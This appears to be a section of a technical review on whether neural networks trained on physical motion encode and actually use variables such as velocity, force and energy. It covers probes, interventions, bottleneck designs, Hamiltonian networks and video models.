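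The rule never receives the hidden state that the network would have had after the real change. Liu and Chen tested the result on motions with and without collisions. They checked the edited velocity, 13 derived quantities (including one proportional to the discs' total kinetic energy), the values that should not change, the future path, and agreement with the simulator's laws. At least 80% of the test motions of each kind had to pass all five checks. One or two directions were not enough, and four was the smallest number tested that worked in at least two of three networks. They then kept the procedure unchanged and trained three new networks.

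| New network | Motions that passed, without collisions | Motions that passed, with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third network failed the 80% requirement, but the plan required success in only two networks. Edits with random vectors of the same length failed in all three networks, and the controls that edited the wrong disc or the wrong time step also gave the expected results.

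The pass rates are less impressive than they look, and weaker evidence than the controls, because the tolerances were wide. The edited velocity could be wrong by about 0.14 to 0.19 and still pass, which is more than either of the two smaller changes. Where nothing collided, a prediction that kept the old velocity but was otherwise perfect would have passed all five checks for those two sizes. If the three sizes were equally common, keeping the old velocity would have scored about 67%, not far below the third network's 71.1%. The check against the simulator's laws was also weak, because in motions with collisions it let the discs overlap by up to 0.10, a fifth of the distance between their centres at contact.

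Wide tolerances probably also explain a negative result. Liu and Chen tried shifting a disc's position by up to 0.20, and the networks passed the basic test whether they received the intended edit, a random one or none. No network passed the test of whether the edit was specific to the right disc. Shifts this small are within the tolerances, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the networks use position.

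Changing both velocity components of a disc at once worked better. The linear rule had learned only from single changes, as had the three networks tested, yet a median of 90.1% of the edited predictions passed, compared with 97.0% when the networks were given the changed velocities directly. Controls that changed the velocity by the same amount in the wrong direction did not reproduce the effect, which suggests that the edit controls the direction of the motion as well as its size.

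The network's design partly explains why its code for velocity looks so compact, at four directions out of 192. Liu and Chen write that an observation directly changes only a block of 16 numbers for each disc, so the hidden states in each pair can differ in at most 32 numbers at the moment of the edit. Each disc has two velocity components, so if the network encodes all of them separately and roughly linearly, it needs at least four directions to carry every request. Liu and Chen say that the four directions need not correspond to named physical quantities and do not form a complete state.

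### Where the correction goes afterwards

In a follow-up, *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) traced the difference between the edited and unedited hidden states after the edit. In the first three networks they examined, the original four directions contained only 0.8% to 13.7% of the difference's squared length after one step.

Most of the difference lay along four new directions in the 192-number hidden state. Chen and Liu found these directions by calculating how the network's own update would carry a small change along each of the four original ones. For every step of the unedited run, they took the Jacobian, a table that gives the effect of a small change in each number of the hidden state on each number of the next one. They applied these tables in order to the original directions to get four new directions at each later step. The new directions contained 86.9% to 97.4% of the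 difference after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after twelve.

Some movement of this kind follows from physics. If an experimenter adds 1 to the spring's momentum, the edited and unedited motions differ only in momentum at first and only in position a quarter of an oscillation later. None of the difference would then lie along a fixed momentum direction, even though the edit is working perfectly.

The network's design is a more likely reason than physics for how much the directions changed in one step. At the next step, the network receives no observation and recalculates the 16-number blocks from the rest of its hidden state, so the correction has to pass through other parts of the network. Physics doesn't explain such a large change because the discs move for only 0.25 time units per step. Without a collision, position would account for only about 2% of the squared difference between the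 two motions, measured relative to typical positions and velocities.

Chen and Liu then tested whether the transported correction still had the right effect. They took an unedited run at a later step, added the correction that the Jacobians predicted, and let the network continue. In nine networks, the transported correction retained between 74% and 103% of the original edit's improvement, with medians above 85% in 17 of the 18 combinations of network and type of motion. Sixteen of the 18 also passed a stricter test. To pass, the original edit had to bring the predicted future closer to the network's own prediction for the changed velocity in at least three quarters of the motions, and the transported correction had to do better than reversed, wrong-disc and other mismatched edits. Because these comparisons measure improvement over no edit, they avoid the problem of wide tolerances and strengthen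 the first study's claim.

The pattern also appeared in three LSTMs, another type of recurrent network, with six directions instead of four. Those edits used the hidden state that the network would have had after the real velocity change, so they don't show that an experimenter could have worked out the correction from the request alone.

A single linear calculation still could not predict the full effect of an edit. When Chen and Liu used the network's response to very small changes to predict what the full edit would do over the next eight steps, the median error was between 19% and 116% of the actual change. An error above 100% is worse than predicting no change. Errors were larger in motions with collisions, where a small difference in velocity can alter when or whether the discs meet.

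The directions used to make an edit were more stable than the directions in which its effects continued. In the first study, Liu and Chen fitted the procedure at one time step and reused it unchanged up to two steps earlier or later. The networks received a new observation at each of these steps, and the procedure passed in two of the three new networks each time. An experimenter who finds a velocity direction just after one observation can therefore probably reuse it just after another, but should not expect it to hold the velocity during the steps between.

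## Networks built so that recoverable variables must be used

Liu and Chen had to search a hidden state of 192 numbers for the few directions that carried velocity. An experimenter can avoid part of this search by building the network so that everything it learns about a motion passes through a handful of numbers. Several groups built such networks between 2018 and 2022, mainly to rediscover known physics.

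### The bottleneck argument and its limit

In a network with a narrow layer, called a bottleneck, an encoder turns a record of the motion into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder makes the prediction from z alone. The motion can therefore affect the prediction only through z. If z has only as many numbers as the task requires, the network must use all of them, and the experimenter knows this without intervening.

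The argument fails if the layer is too wide. All of network A's predictions pass through a layer of three numbers, but the network never uses the third, E. A layer of two numbers would have no room for E.

Even at the right width, the argument doesn't establish what the numbers mean. An encoder could replace position and momentum with

a = q + p,  b = q − p

and the decoder could recover them as q = (a + b)/2 and p = (a − b)/2. The predictions would be identical. For q = 0.6 and p = 0.8, the bottleneck holds a = 1.4 and b = −0.2. Raising a by 1 gives q = 1.1 and p = 1.3, so editing one number changes both physical variables. The new variables also follow a law as simple as the original one:

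a′ = a cos Δt − b sin Δt,  b′ = b cos Δt + a sin Δt

A linear probe can undo this mixture, but any invertible remixing of the variables predicts equally well, including nonlinear ones such as network B's energy and angle. The designer has to add another assumption to favour one set of variables over the others.

### SciNet: a few numbers and a question

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes SciNet, a network that compresses a series of observations into a bottleneck of a few latent neurons. The decoder receives the values of these neurons and, as a second input, a question, such as the time at which to predict a position, so the bottleneck only has to keep the information needed to answer these questions.

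In most of the experiments, the extra assumption was that the latent numbers should be statistically independent. Training adds random noise to each latent neuron and applies a penalty, weighted by β, to neurons that carry information.

SciNet's first test was a simulated pendulum with friction. The network received 50 positions from the first five seconds and had to predict the position at any time up to ten seconds. The stiffness and friction varied independently, while the mass, starting amplitude and phase stayed fixed. SciNet's error was below 2% of the amplitude. One latent neuron followed the friction almost linearly, another followed the stiffness, and a third stayed nearly constant.

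The network had to keep two numbers' worth of information to predict this well, but the labels "stiffness" and "friction" depend on the data. Every motion started from the same amplitude, so the starting energy was within about 5% of half the stiffness, and the second neuron encoded that energy almost as well as it encoded stiffness. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that their results rely on uncorrelated sampling. Even independence doesn't always single out one pair of variables, because if q and p are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then q + p and q − p are also independent.

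In their second experiment, a free particle hits another particle that turns on a rod. With both masses and the length of the rod set to 1, the total angular momentum is J = ω − v, where ω is the rod's angular velocity and v is the free particle's velocity in one direction. The question gives the free particle's path after the collision and asks where the rotating particle will be. The rod's new angular velocity is

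ω′ = J + v′

where v′ is the free particle's new velocity. For example, if ω = 2 and v = −1 before the collision, then J = 3, and a new velocity of v′ = −0.5 gives ω′ = 2.5. The question already supplies v′, so J is all that the decoder needs from the observations. SciNet had one latent neuron here, and its error was below 4% of the rod's length. The neuron followed J.

This is much better evidence of use than a probe that finds energy in a network that predicts the next state, where the full state makes energy redundant. The neuron could still have stored J³, which determines J equally well. Iten and colleagues suggest that conservation laws emerge naturally from compressing data and asking questions about several objects together, but their result depended heavily on the question they chose. If they had asked where the rotating particle was before the collision, the network would have needed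 ω instead.

SciNet's solar-system experiment used a different assumption, that the latent numbers should change in a simple way. SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth and predicted them for later weeks. Between steps, it could only add a learned constant to each of its two latent numbers. The data were 3,665 weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime, simulated with circular orbits.

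The network stored linear combinations of the two planets' angles around the Sun. On circular orbits, each angle advances by a constant amount every week, whereas Mars sometimes reverses direction as seen from the Earth. The restriction therefore favoured the Sun-centred angles, but it could not separate them, because the sum of two steadily advancing angles also advances steadily. On an elliptical orbit, the angle doesn't advance steadily, so the restriction would favour another variable.

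Liao and Cao list SciNet among the methods that decode physical quantities without a causal intervention. Iten and colleagues, who built SciNet, identified what its latent neurons represent by plotting their activations against known quantities. The bottleneck still provides some evidence that the network uses these neurons, because they are the decoder's only source of information about the motion.

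### Messages that add up like forces

A graph network treats each particle as a node and each pair of particles as an edge. One learned function computes a message for each pair, the network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a second function turns the total into a prediction. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained such networks to predict the accelerations of four or eight simulated particles. They extended an earlier study, *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), which had matched messages to forces in gravity-like and spring-like systems.

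The sum restricts how the network can remix the forces. Write e for a message, f for the force it stands for and φ for the second function, and ignore the masses. If the network is right about single pairs, φ(e) = f. If it is also right when several particles act at once, then

φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

so φ must be linear. If the messages also have only as many components as the force, φ is invertible, and the messages are linear transformations of the forces. Suppose instead that the messages were cubed forces. Forces of 1 and 2 would give a total message of 9, whose cube root is 2.08, while the correct total force is 3. A message with components fx + fy and fx − fy would work perfectly, however, so the q + p problem remains.

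The derivation assumes perfect predictions for any number of particles. If the number of particles is fixed, each message could also contain a constant that the second function subtracts, and some of the formulas Cranmer and colleagues recovered do contain small constants.

They compared a standard network, whose messages had 100 components, with three networks whose messages were limited in different ways. The first had messages with only two or three components, the same number as the force. The other two kept many components, but one penalised their size, while the other added noise to them and penalised the information they carried. For each network, they took the two or three message components that varied most and measured how well a weighted sum of the true force components predicted each one.

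| Simulated force | Standard | Two or three components | Size penalty | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Electric charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r attraction, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r attraction, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r² attraction, 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r² attraction, 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
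| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

The narrow messages matched the forces in all eight systems. Cranmer and colleagues say the size penalty gave the highest correlations, but it failed completely for charges.

The argument above implies that a linear probe should be able to recover the force from an accurate standard network's messages. The near-zero scores for the standard network don't rule this out, because they come from a reverse probe, and unused components that vary a great deal could mask the ones that carry the force. Narrowing the channel mainly removes the messages' other contents.

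Cranmer and colleagues then used symbolic regression to find formulas for the messages. For two-dimensional springs, with Δx and Δy the separations and r the distance, the leading component was approximately

(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r)

The factor 1 − 1/r is the correct law for a spring of natural length 1. The weights 0.60 and 1.36 show the mixture of the two force components that this network happened to learn.

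### Masses from thirty years of orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied this approach to the real solar system. They used NASA's positions and velocities for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals, training on thirty years of data and validating on three. The network had to learn both the force law and a single number for each body.

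They built in two of Newton's laws. For each of the 465 pairs, the network computes one force vector and applies it to the two bodies in opposite directions. It then divides the total force on each body by that body's learned number s. These two steps give s a physical meaning that a bottleneck alone would not. If the network predicts both accelerations correctly, then for bodies of mass m₁ and m₂ at distance r,

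F/s₁ = Gm₂/r²,  F/s₂ = Gm₁/r²

and dividing one equation by the other gives s₂/s₁ = m₂/m₁. The learned numbers must therefore be proportional to the masses. Multiplying every force and every s by ten would change nothing, so Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's number at 1.

Over ten training runs, the learned masses had an average error of 9.1%. Symbolic regression on the network's forces gave Newton's law of gravitation. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the learned force function with this formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies that have little effect on the motion of others. Mercury and Venus, for example, have no moons, so the data contain little information about their masses.

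Lemos and colleagues recovered the law where Vafa and colleagues did not, but they gave their network far more help. They say the result was possible only because they built in Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry, and that spherical coordinates and logarithms made learning easier. Their work shows that a network can find the missing part of a theory that is already largely specified.

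### A scalar that generates the motion

Hamiltonian networks, which Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019, restrict the form of the law instead of the number of variables. The network receives q and p and outputs one number H. The motion then follows from the slopes of H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For the spring, H = (q² + p²)/2 gives dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, as it should. Under these equations, H changes at the rate

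(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

whatever function the network has learned. The design therefore guarantees that the motion conserves H, apart from small numerical errors. It doesn't guarantee that H is the energy. If the network receives the true q and p and its slopes are right everywhere, H can differ from the energy only by an added constant. Greydanus and colleagues found such an offset in practice.

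The network doesn't use the value of H in this report's sense, because its predictions depend only on the slopes of H. Adding 1.5 to the output H doesn't change the motion. Replacing the output with a constant makes all the slopes zero, and the spring stops. Neither edit produces a spring with more energy. To test what would happen with one more joule, Greydanus and colleagues suggest instead moving the state itself in the direction that increases H. This changes q and p together with H, so the edit is consistent.

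A conservation law built into a network can also be wrong for the system being modeled. On measurements from a real pendulum with slight friction, the network roughly conserved energy even though the pendulum lost it.

The remixing problem returns when the network has to find its own coordinates. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Hamiltonian network on images of a pendulum, which it compressed to two numbers. Suppose such a network were trained on images of the spring and stored a = q + p as its position and b = q − p as its momentum. Since da/dt = −b and db/dt = a, the equations would hold exactly with H = −(a² + b²)/2, which is −2 times the energy. Greydanus and colleagues also used a training penalty to make the second number resemble the rate of change of the first. That would rule out most mixtures, but not the pair q + p and p − q, because p − q is the rate of change of q + p. On this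 spring, q + p is √2 times the position an eighth of an oscillation later, and this later position obeys the same law. With this pair, H is twice the energy. H is a multiple of the energy in both cases, so the network's conserved quantity is easier to identify than its "position".

*On Learning Hamiltonian Systems from Data* (2019) reports learning a pendulum's energy from coordinates distorted in several ways, and from films. *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* estimates velocity from successive positions and uses it in place of momentum. Velocity and momentum are equal for the pendulum in that study, which has mass and length both 1. For a spring of mass m, the same substitution would give the energy divided by m.

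Lagrangian networks take position q and velocity v as inputs. They learn a scalar L and obtain the motion from the rule that ∂L/∂v changes at the rate ∂L/∂q. For the spring, L = (v² − q²)/2 gives dv/dt = −q. Multiplying L by five leaves the motion unchanged but multiplies the energy calculated from L by five. Adding qv to L also leaves the motion unchanged, but the network's momentum, ∂L/∂v, becomes v + q. Predicting the motion accurately therefore constrains L even less than it constrains the energy function of a Hamiltonian network that receives the true q and p.

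Splitting the scalar into parts makes it easier to interpret. *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2023) uses one network for kinetic energy and another for potential energy, so each can be compared with its true value. Cranmer and colleagues built a Hamiltonian graph network that sums an energy for each particle and each pair of particles. For charges q₁ and q₂, symbolic regression on the pair energy gave 0.0019q₁q₂/r, which has the correct form. They had to penalise the pair energy during training because it could otherwise include part of the single-particle energy.

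*Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) attributes these networks' predictive advantage mainly to a simpler assumption, that position changes at the rate given by velocity, rather than to better energy conservation, the usual explanation. Ordinary networks can include this assumption without an energy function, and it also holds for systems with friction. Hamiltonian networks kept an advantage in systems described by coordinates such as angles. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, note that the Hamiltonian form doesn't ensure an accurate energy function, because standard networks favour smooth functions and miss fine detail. Their network learns separate energies for the interactions, and it was more accurate over long runs and at energies outside the training range.

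### Orbit transformers with a short memory

Liu and colleagues tried to recover a force from an ordinary transformer using much weaker assumptions. They simulated single planets on elliptical orbits around a fixed star with GM = 1, and recorded 100 positions at intervals of 0.2. They then made three changes to Vafa and colleagues' approach.

The first change was to use continuous coordinates instead of bins. A network that treats every bin as a separate symbol has to learn which bins are neighbours. In tests on simple oscillations, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the coordinate's variance, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

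Continuous predictions drifted badly in long runs, and the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew away. Liu and colleagues' second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better 50-step predictions than bins at every data size they tried.

Neither change was enough to make the network encode force accurately. That required limiting how many past positions the network could see. The following table gives the approximate R² of linear probes.

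| Positions the network can see | Force | Size and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The researchers conclude that training with a short context produces a "Newtonian" network, which calculates forces, while training with a long context produces a "Keplerian" network, which fits an ellipse. Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate scores. The networks with long contexts predicted more accurately.

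A context of two positions is a bottleneck in time. Two positions in a plane are four numbers, just enough to determine the planet's motion. From these, the network has to compute how far the path will bend away from a straight line, which for short steps is nearly proportional to the force. A network that sees 100 positions can instead average out errors by fitting the whole curve. The results fit this account. The force probes also included the force's magnitude, which a linear probe can't obtain just by combining three positions.

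But Liu and colleagues probed their networks without intervening on them. Both kinds of network encode both sets of quantities with an R² of about 0.9 or more, so they differ only in how precisely they encode them. Liu and colleagues also report the best score from many layers, and the layer with that score may not matter for the prediction.

The steps are also too long for a simple force calculation on some of the orbits. On a circular orbit of radius 1, the force bends the path by about 0.04 per step. On the smallest and most elongated orbits, the planet comes within 0.1 of the star, where the acceleration is 100. Applying that force for a full step would bend the path by 4 units, but the orbit is only 1 unit long. A network that predicts such orbits accurately must do more than apply the force at one point for a full step. On the wide orbits, the missing test is again to double the encoded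 force and see whether the predicted path bends twice as much.

### Leakage, accuracy and the number of variables

A narrow channel can carry more than its designer intended because, as Iten and colleagues note, a single real number can store an unlimited amount of information. For example, alternating the digits of q = 0.6135 and p = 0.8027 stores both as 0.68103257. To rule this out, they require a smooth decoder, one without jumps or sharp corners. They prove that if the correct answers depend on n independent quantities, a smooth decoder needs at least n latent numbers.

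The proof assumes exact answers, which trained networks only approximate. A line that zigzags across a unit square in ten evenly spaced rows passes within 0.05 of nearly every point, so one number, the position along the line, can roughly encode both coordinates. A low prediction error therefore doesn't completely rule out leakage. Noise in the bottleneck makes such encodings harder to use, because a small change in the stored number can move the decoded point to another row. SciNet includes this noise, but in the collision experiment Iten and colleagues set β to zero, which allowed the network to make the noise negligible.

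In graph networks, information can also bypass the messages. The function that receives the summed messages also receives the particle's own position and velocity, so it can calculate friction without any message. The guarantee therefore covers only the information the function needs about other particles.

Replacing the learned channel with a formula is a good test for leakage, because predictions should get worse if the messages contain something important that the formula omits. Lemos and colleagues found that Newton's formula predicted the orbits better than the network from which they had extracted it, and with refitted masses it did as well as Newtonian gravity with the true masses. Cranmer and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated clumps of dark matter, where they did not know the correct formula. They predicted how dense each clump's surroundings were, and kept the densest cases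 out of training. The formula's error was higher than the network's on the training data (0.081 against 0.063) but lower on the densest cases (0.089 against 0.142), so whatever the formula left out had helped only on data similar to the training data.

A bottleneck might also make a network less accurate. Iten and colleagues say that SciNet doesn't yet perform as well as methods adapted to particular systems. In the graph networks, the effect on accuracy depended on the method. Limiting messages to two or three components changed the test error by less than 18% in either direction across twelve simulations, while the information penalty raised it in all twelve, by a factor of up to about 69. The Hamiltonian version cut the standard network's error by a factor of eleven for three-dimensional springs but nearly tripled it for three-dimensional charges. An assumption that suits the system can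 therefore improve predictions as well as make them easier to interpret.

Building the narrow graph networks required knowing the dimension of the force in advance, which is easy for particles in ordinary space but not for an unfamiliar system. One solution is to start with too many numbers and penalise the unnecessary ones. This worked for SciNet's pendulum, where the third neuron stayed nearly constant, but the same general approach failed for charges in the graph networks.

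Another solution is to train networks with latent layers of different widths and see where the error stops falling. Iten and colleagues did this for qubits, the basic units of quantum computers. A pure state takes two real numbers to describe for one qubit and six for two qubits. SciNet's error fell as its latent layer grew to two neurons for one qubit and six for two. When the measurements it received did not determine the state, the error stayed high at every width, so the test can also reveal missing data.

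The number of variables found this way depends on the data and the questions as well as the system. SciNet needed two variables for its pendulum because every motion began the same way. If the starting position and velocity had also varied, it would have needed four.

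## Video models: where motion can be read and where it matters

Most of the networks discussed so far received positions as numbers, so a probe that found position in them might only have recovered the input. A video model receives pixels. A clip of 16 colour frames, each 256 pixels square, has about 3.1 million numbers, and none of them is the position of a ball. As *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) points out, a single frame doesn't contain velocity, so a model has to compare frames to find it. We therefore usually learn more from decoding velocity in a video model than in a network that received the physical state.

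The difference is smaller in very simple scenes. Suppose a white ball crosses a black background. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number and adding up the results gives the ball's horizontal position, up to a fixed factor. Subtracting the sums for two frames gives its velocity. Both steps are weighted sums, so a linear probe on the raw pixels could recover position and velocity. Varied backgrounds, lighting and objects make this much harder.

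Large video models are also not strictly dynamics models. Many of them process a whole clip at once and learn to fill in hidden parts or remove noise. Finding velocity in such a model can show that it measured the motion in a clip, but not that it predicted motion.

### Speed first, direction later

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of video encoders that learn from videos with parts hidden. VideoMAE-v2 learns to restore the missing pixels, while V-JEPA 2 has a second network, the predictor, that learns to predict the encoder's hidden states for the missing parts. The researchers froze the encoders and fitted linear probes to hidden states averaged over each clip. Their data included 392 simulated clips, seen from above, of a ball rolling in a straight line in one of eight directions at one of seven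 speeds. Another 280 clips showed a ball accelerating from rest.

The probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network (layer 8 of 24 in V-JEPA 2 Large). At about the same depth, the accuracy of probes that distinguished physically possible videos from impossible ones rose from near 50% to between 85% and 95%. Probe scores were highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

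Speed may be easier to read than direction because a fast ball changes more pixels between frames, whichever way it rolls. Direction also depends on where the changes occur. In the early layers, the signals for direction were specific to particular places in the picture. From layer 8, a small patch of the picture was often enough to read direction, and a probe trained on one half of the picture began to work on the other half.

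The acceleration result is confounded with average speed. Every accelerating ball started from rest and rolled for the same time, so its acceleration determined its average speed, and a probe could have recovered acceleration from speed. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoder doesn't need to compute velocity first to find acceleration. These clips can't show that, but the conclusion could be tested with clips in which the balls start at different speeds.

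Position can also reveal direction. The balls' starting positions were independent of direction and lay within a square 4 metres wide, but the fastest balls travelled about 4.4 metres, so their final positions depended strongly on direction. A linear probe that read only the final position would get an R² of about 0.6 for the cosine of the direction. The encoder's best layers reached an R² of 0.97 for direction, so this confound matters mainly for the lower scores in early layers. The confound was much worse in the clips used in *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), where position at the first time step was enough to determine direction. Probes on SigLIP, an encoder for still images, identified the direction in 97.4% of those clips, compared with 98.8% for a version of V-JEPA.

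### A ring of directions

Around layer 8, Joseph and colleagues found many units whose activation followed the direction of motion θ as

activation = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

where the three β values differ between units. A unit with β₁ = β₂ = 1, for example, is most active when the ball moves at 45°. The units' preferred directions covered the whole circle, and the encoder's states for different directions formed a ring. This is a circular code, which a linear probe can read if its targets are cos θ and sin θ instead of the angle itself.

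Joseph and colleagues argue that the encoder separates speed from direction instead of storing the horizontal and vertical velocities. But a network that stored those velocities could also produce a ring. For motion at speed v in direction θ, the velocities are v cos θ and v sin θ, and a unit that adds them is most active at 45°. Units that weight them differently are most active for other directions. The ring's size would help distinguish the two codes. Doubling the speed should double the ring's radius if the encoder stores the two velocities, but leave it unchanged if the encoder stores direction separately.

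They also estimated how many dimensions encode direction. They fitted a probe, removed the dimensions it used from the hidden states, fitted another, and repeated this until the probes failed. Around layer 8, direction remained decodable for 40 to 50 rounds, so they describe its code as high-dimensional.

This count depends heavily on the method. Let s be the vector of covariances between cos θ and each number in the hidden state h, and let ŝ be s rescaled to length 1. After ŝ is ablated, the covariance of cos θ with the hidden state is s − (ŝ · s)ŝ = 0, so no linear probe can recover cos θ on those data. If the plane spanned by s and the matching vector for sin θ is removed, linear probes can't recover the direction of motion at all, so removing two dimensions is enough. The repeated method needs more rounds because a probe's weights also compensate for noise and usually don't point along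 s. Its 40 to 50 rounds show that many different probes can succeed, but not that the code needs that many dimensions.

### Steering that changed only a probe's reading

Joseph and colleagues next tried to steer the direction of motion. They edited hidden states at layer 8 so that up to 20 of their probes would read a direction of 90°, then checked the result with another probe, trained on different clips. That probe's average error relative to 90° fell from 82.9° to 11.9°. Edits based on only one to five probes left an error of more than 50°.

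The probe used to check the edit read the edited layer itself, so the test involved neither the encoder's later layers nor V-JEPA 2's predictor. The experiment therefore shows that separately trained probes respond to the same edit, but not that the model uses direction. Network A, which stores the spring's energy but does not use it, would pass the same test. The conference abstract of *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* accordingly refers to changing "the decoded direction".

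V-JEPA 2's predictor allows a better test. An experimenter could edit the direction at layer 8, run the rest of the encoder and the predictor, and compare the forecast with the one for a ball that really moves at 90°.

In a different experiment, Joseph and colleagues intervened on the encoder's computation by blocking attention between nearby patches in the layers where direction becomes readable. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy at telling possible videos from impossible ones fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at classifying still images barely changed (33.7% to 33.1%). Local attention therefore helps make motion readable. This result also comes from probes, so it doesn't show what the model's forecasts depend on.

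They also found that the probes for motion direction and for physical possibility used nearly unrelated directions in the hidden state, and concluded that the encoder doesn't reuse motion direction when it separates possible from impossible videos. But a network can compute one quantity from another and store the result separately, as network A does if it calculates its energy from q and p.

### The most readable blocks are not the most influential

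*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) studied three video diffusion models: WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a video remains. In these models, a transformer of about 30 blocks carries out each step. It works on a latent, a compressed version of the video produced by a separate network called the autoencoder.

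To examine existing videos, Esmati and colleagues ran this process backwards, from the video to noise, and recorded the hidden states along the way. They trained linear probes to tell possible videos from impossible ones, such as those where an object vanishes behind a screen. Halfway through the process, the probes on WAN averaged 81.3% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2 Large. The best blocks were in the middle or later part of each transformer (block 22 in WAN, 21 in CogVideoX and 17 in LTX).

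They then generated videos while adding random noise to the output of one block at a time. In WAN, noise in blocks 0 to 8 reduced the plausibility score most, with the largest effects around blocks 3 to 5. The first few blocks mattered most in CogVideoX, and both early and late blocks mattered in LTX. In WAN and CogVideoX, plausibility was easiest to read in different blocks from those where noise reduced the score most.

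We would expect this mismatch from a calculation with several steps. Suppose a network holds q and p in its first layer and uses them to compute the spring's energy in its fifth. A linear probe finds no energy in the first layer, but without that layer's output the network can't compute the energy later. The highest probe score is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will have the most effect, although researchers often use it to choose a layer, as Liao and Cao did.

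Adding noise to a whole block can disturb colour, shape and background as well as motion, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a physical variable. Noise in an early block also passes through more of the transformer. Esmati and colleagues scored each generated video by running it backwards and applying their plausibility probe to the hidden states, so a blurred or distorted video might score badly even if its objects moved correctly. Tracking the objects in the generated videos would help, as would checking whether the same blocks have the most effect on something unrelated to physics, such as colour. To test whether a model uses velocity, the experimenter would have to edit only the part of the block's output that encodes velocity.

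Esmati and colleagues also claim that the transformer itself constructs the physical information, because linear probes on the latents scored 50%, the same as guessing. Ghorbani (2026) disputes this in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*. Ghorbani used latents from Wan 2.1, the model family that includes WAN-1.3B, to calculate how much each part of the picture changed between consecutive frames. A linear probe on these amounts picked out the impossible video in 78% of pairs. The latents therefore contained information about plausibility, in a form that a linear probe on the raw latents missed. The transformer may have made that information easier to read.

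Esmati and colleagues say in their paper's subtitle that video diffusion models "know more than they show". Ghorbani tested a similar idea on models that generate human movement from text. At each step, these models produce an estimate of the finished motion. Once Ghorbani had tuned all the probes equally well, adding a layer's hidden states to this estimate improved the reading of balance and flight by at most 0.01. The one clear exception was the speed at which a jumping body falls, where the hidden states added about 0.08 to R² early in the process. A probe can therefore seem to reveal hidden knowledge when the hidden states are merely easier to read than the output.

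### Removing position from Wan

In *RIGIDBENCH*, Jain and Wu (2026) simulated 5,000 videos of everyday objects falling, bouncing, rolling and colliding, and ran them through Wan 2.2 TI2V-5B, a diffusion model with about five billion weights. They added noise to each video's latent, then recorded the model's hidden states at all 30 blocks. For each object and short time slot, they averaged the hidden states at the places where the object appeared, so they could probe for the state of one object at one time.

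Position and contact with other objects were readable from the first block. Across all blocks and noise levels, linear probes recovered position with an average R² of 0.71, compared with 0.39 in an untrained copy. The gap was smaller with multi-layer probes (0.88 against 0.77) because the latent and the picture's layout already contain much of the information. Linear probes for velocity had an average R² of −15.

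Jain and Wu then removed the directions that encoded position, on average 34 of the 3,072 dimensions, using the same kind of repeated procedure as Joseph and colleagues. They measured the model's denoising loss, its error in calculating how to turn the noisy video into a clean one.

| Subspace removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| Position directions | 0.602 |
| High-variance directions, matched for the variance removed | 0.023 |
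| Random directions, matched for number | 0.012 |

The position directions had a far larger effect than either control, so the model depends on something in that subspace. This is stronger evidence of use than a probe score, but it doesn't show that the encoded position controls where the model places an object, because the loss covers the whole picture and rises whether the object moves to the wrong place, changes shape or disappears. To test this, an experimenter would replace one object's encoded position with another's and check whether the generated object appears in the new place and continues along the right path.

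The subspace may also contain more than the positions of objects. Jain and Wu removed it from the hidden states for the entire picture, including the background, where the model may use the same directions to encode where each part belongs. They also measured position in the coordinates of each simulated room. If the surfaces that hold the objects have different coordinates in different rooms, a probe could estimate an object's position partly from features that identify the room. Removing those directions would then make it harder to reconstruct the background.

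The variance-matched control also has a gap, because the edit sets the removed components to zero instead of to their average. A component that stays between 99.9 and 100.1 has almost no variance, but setting it to zero changes it by about 100. The control matched the variance that the edit removed but not this constant part. If the position directions contain large constant values, removing them would disturb the model much more than the control did. Replacing each component with its average would avoid the problem.

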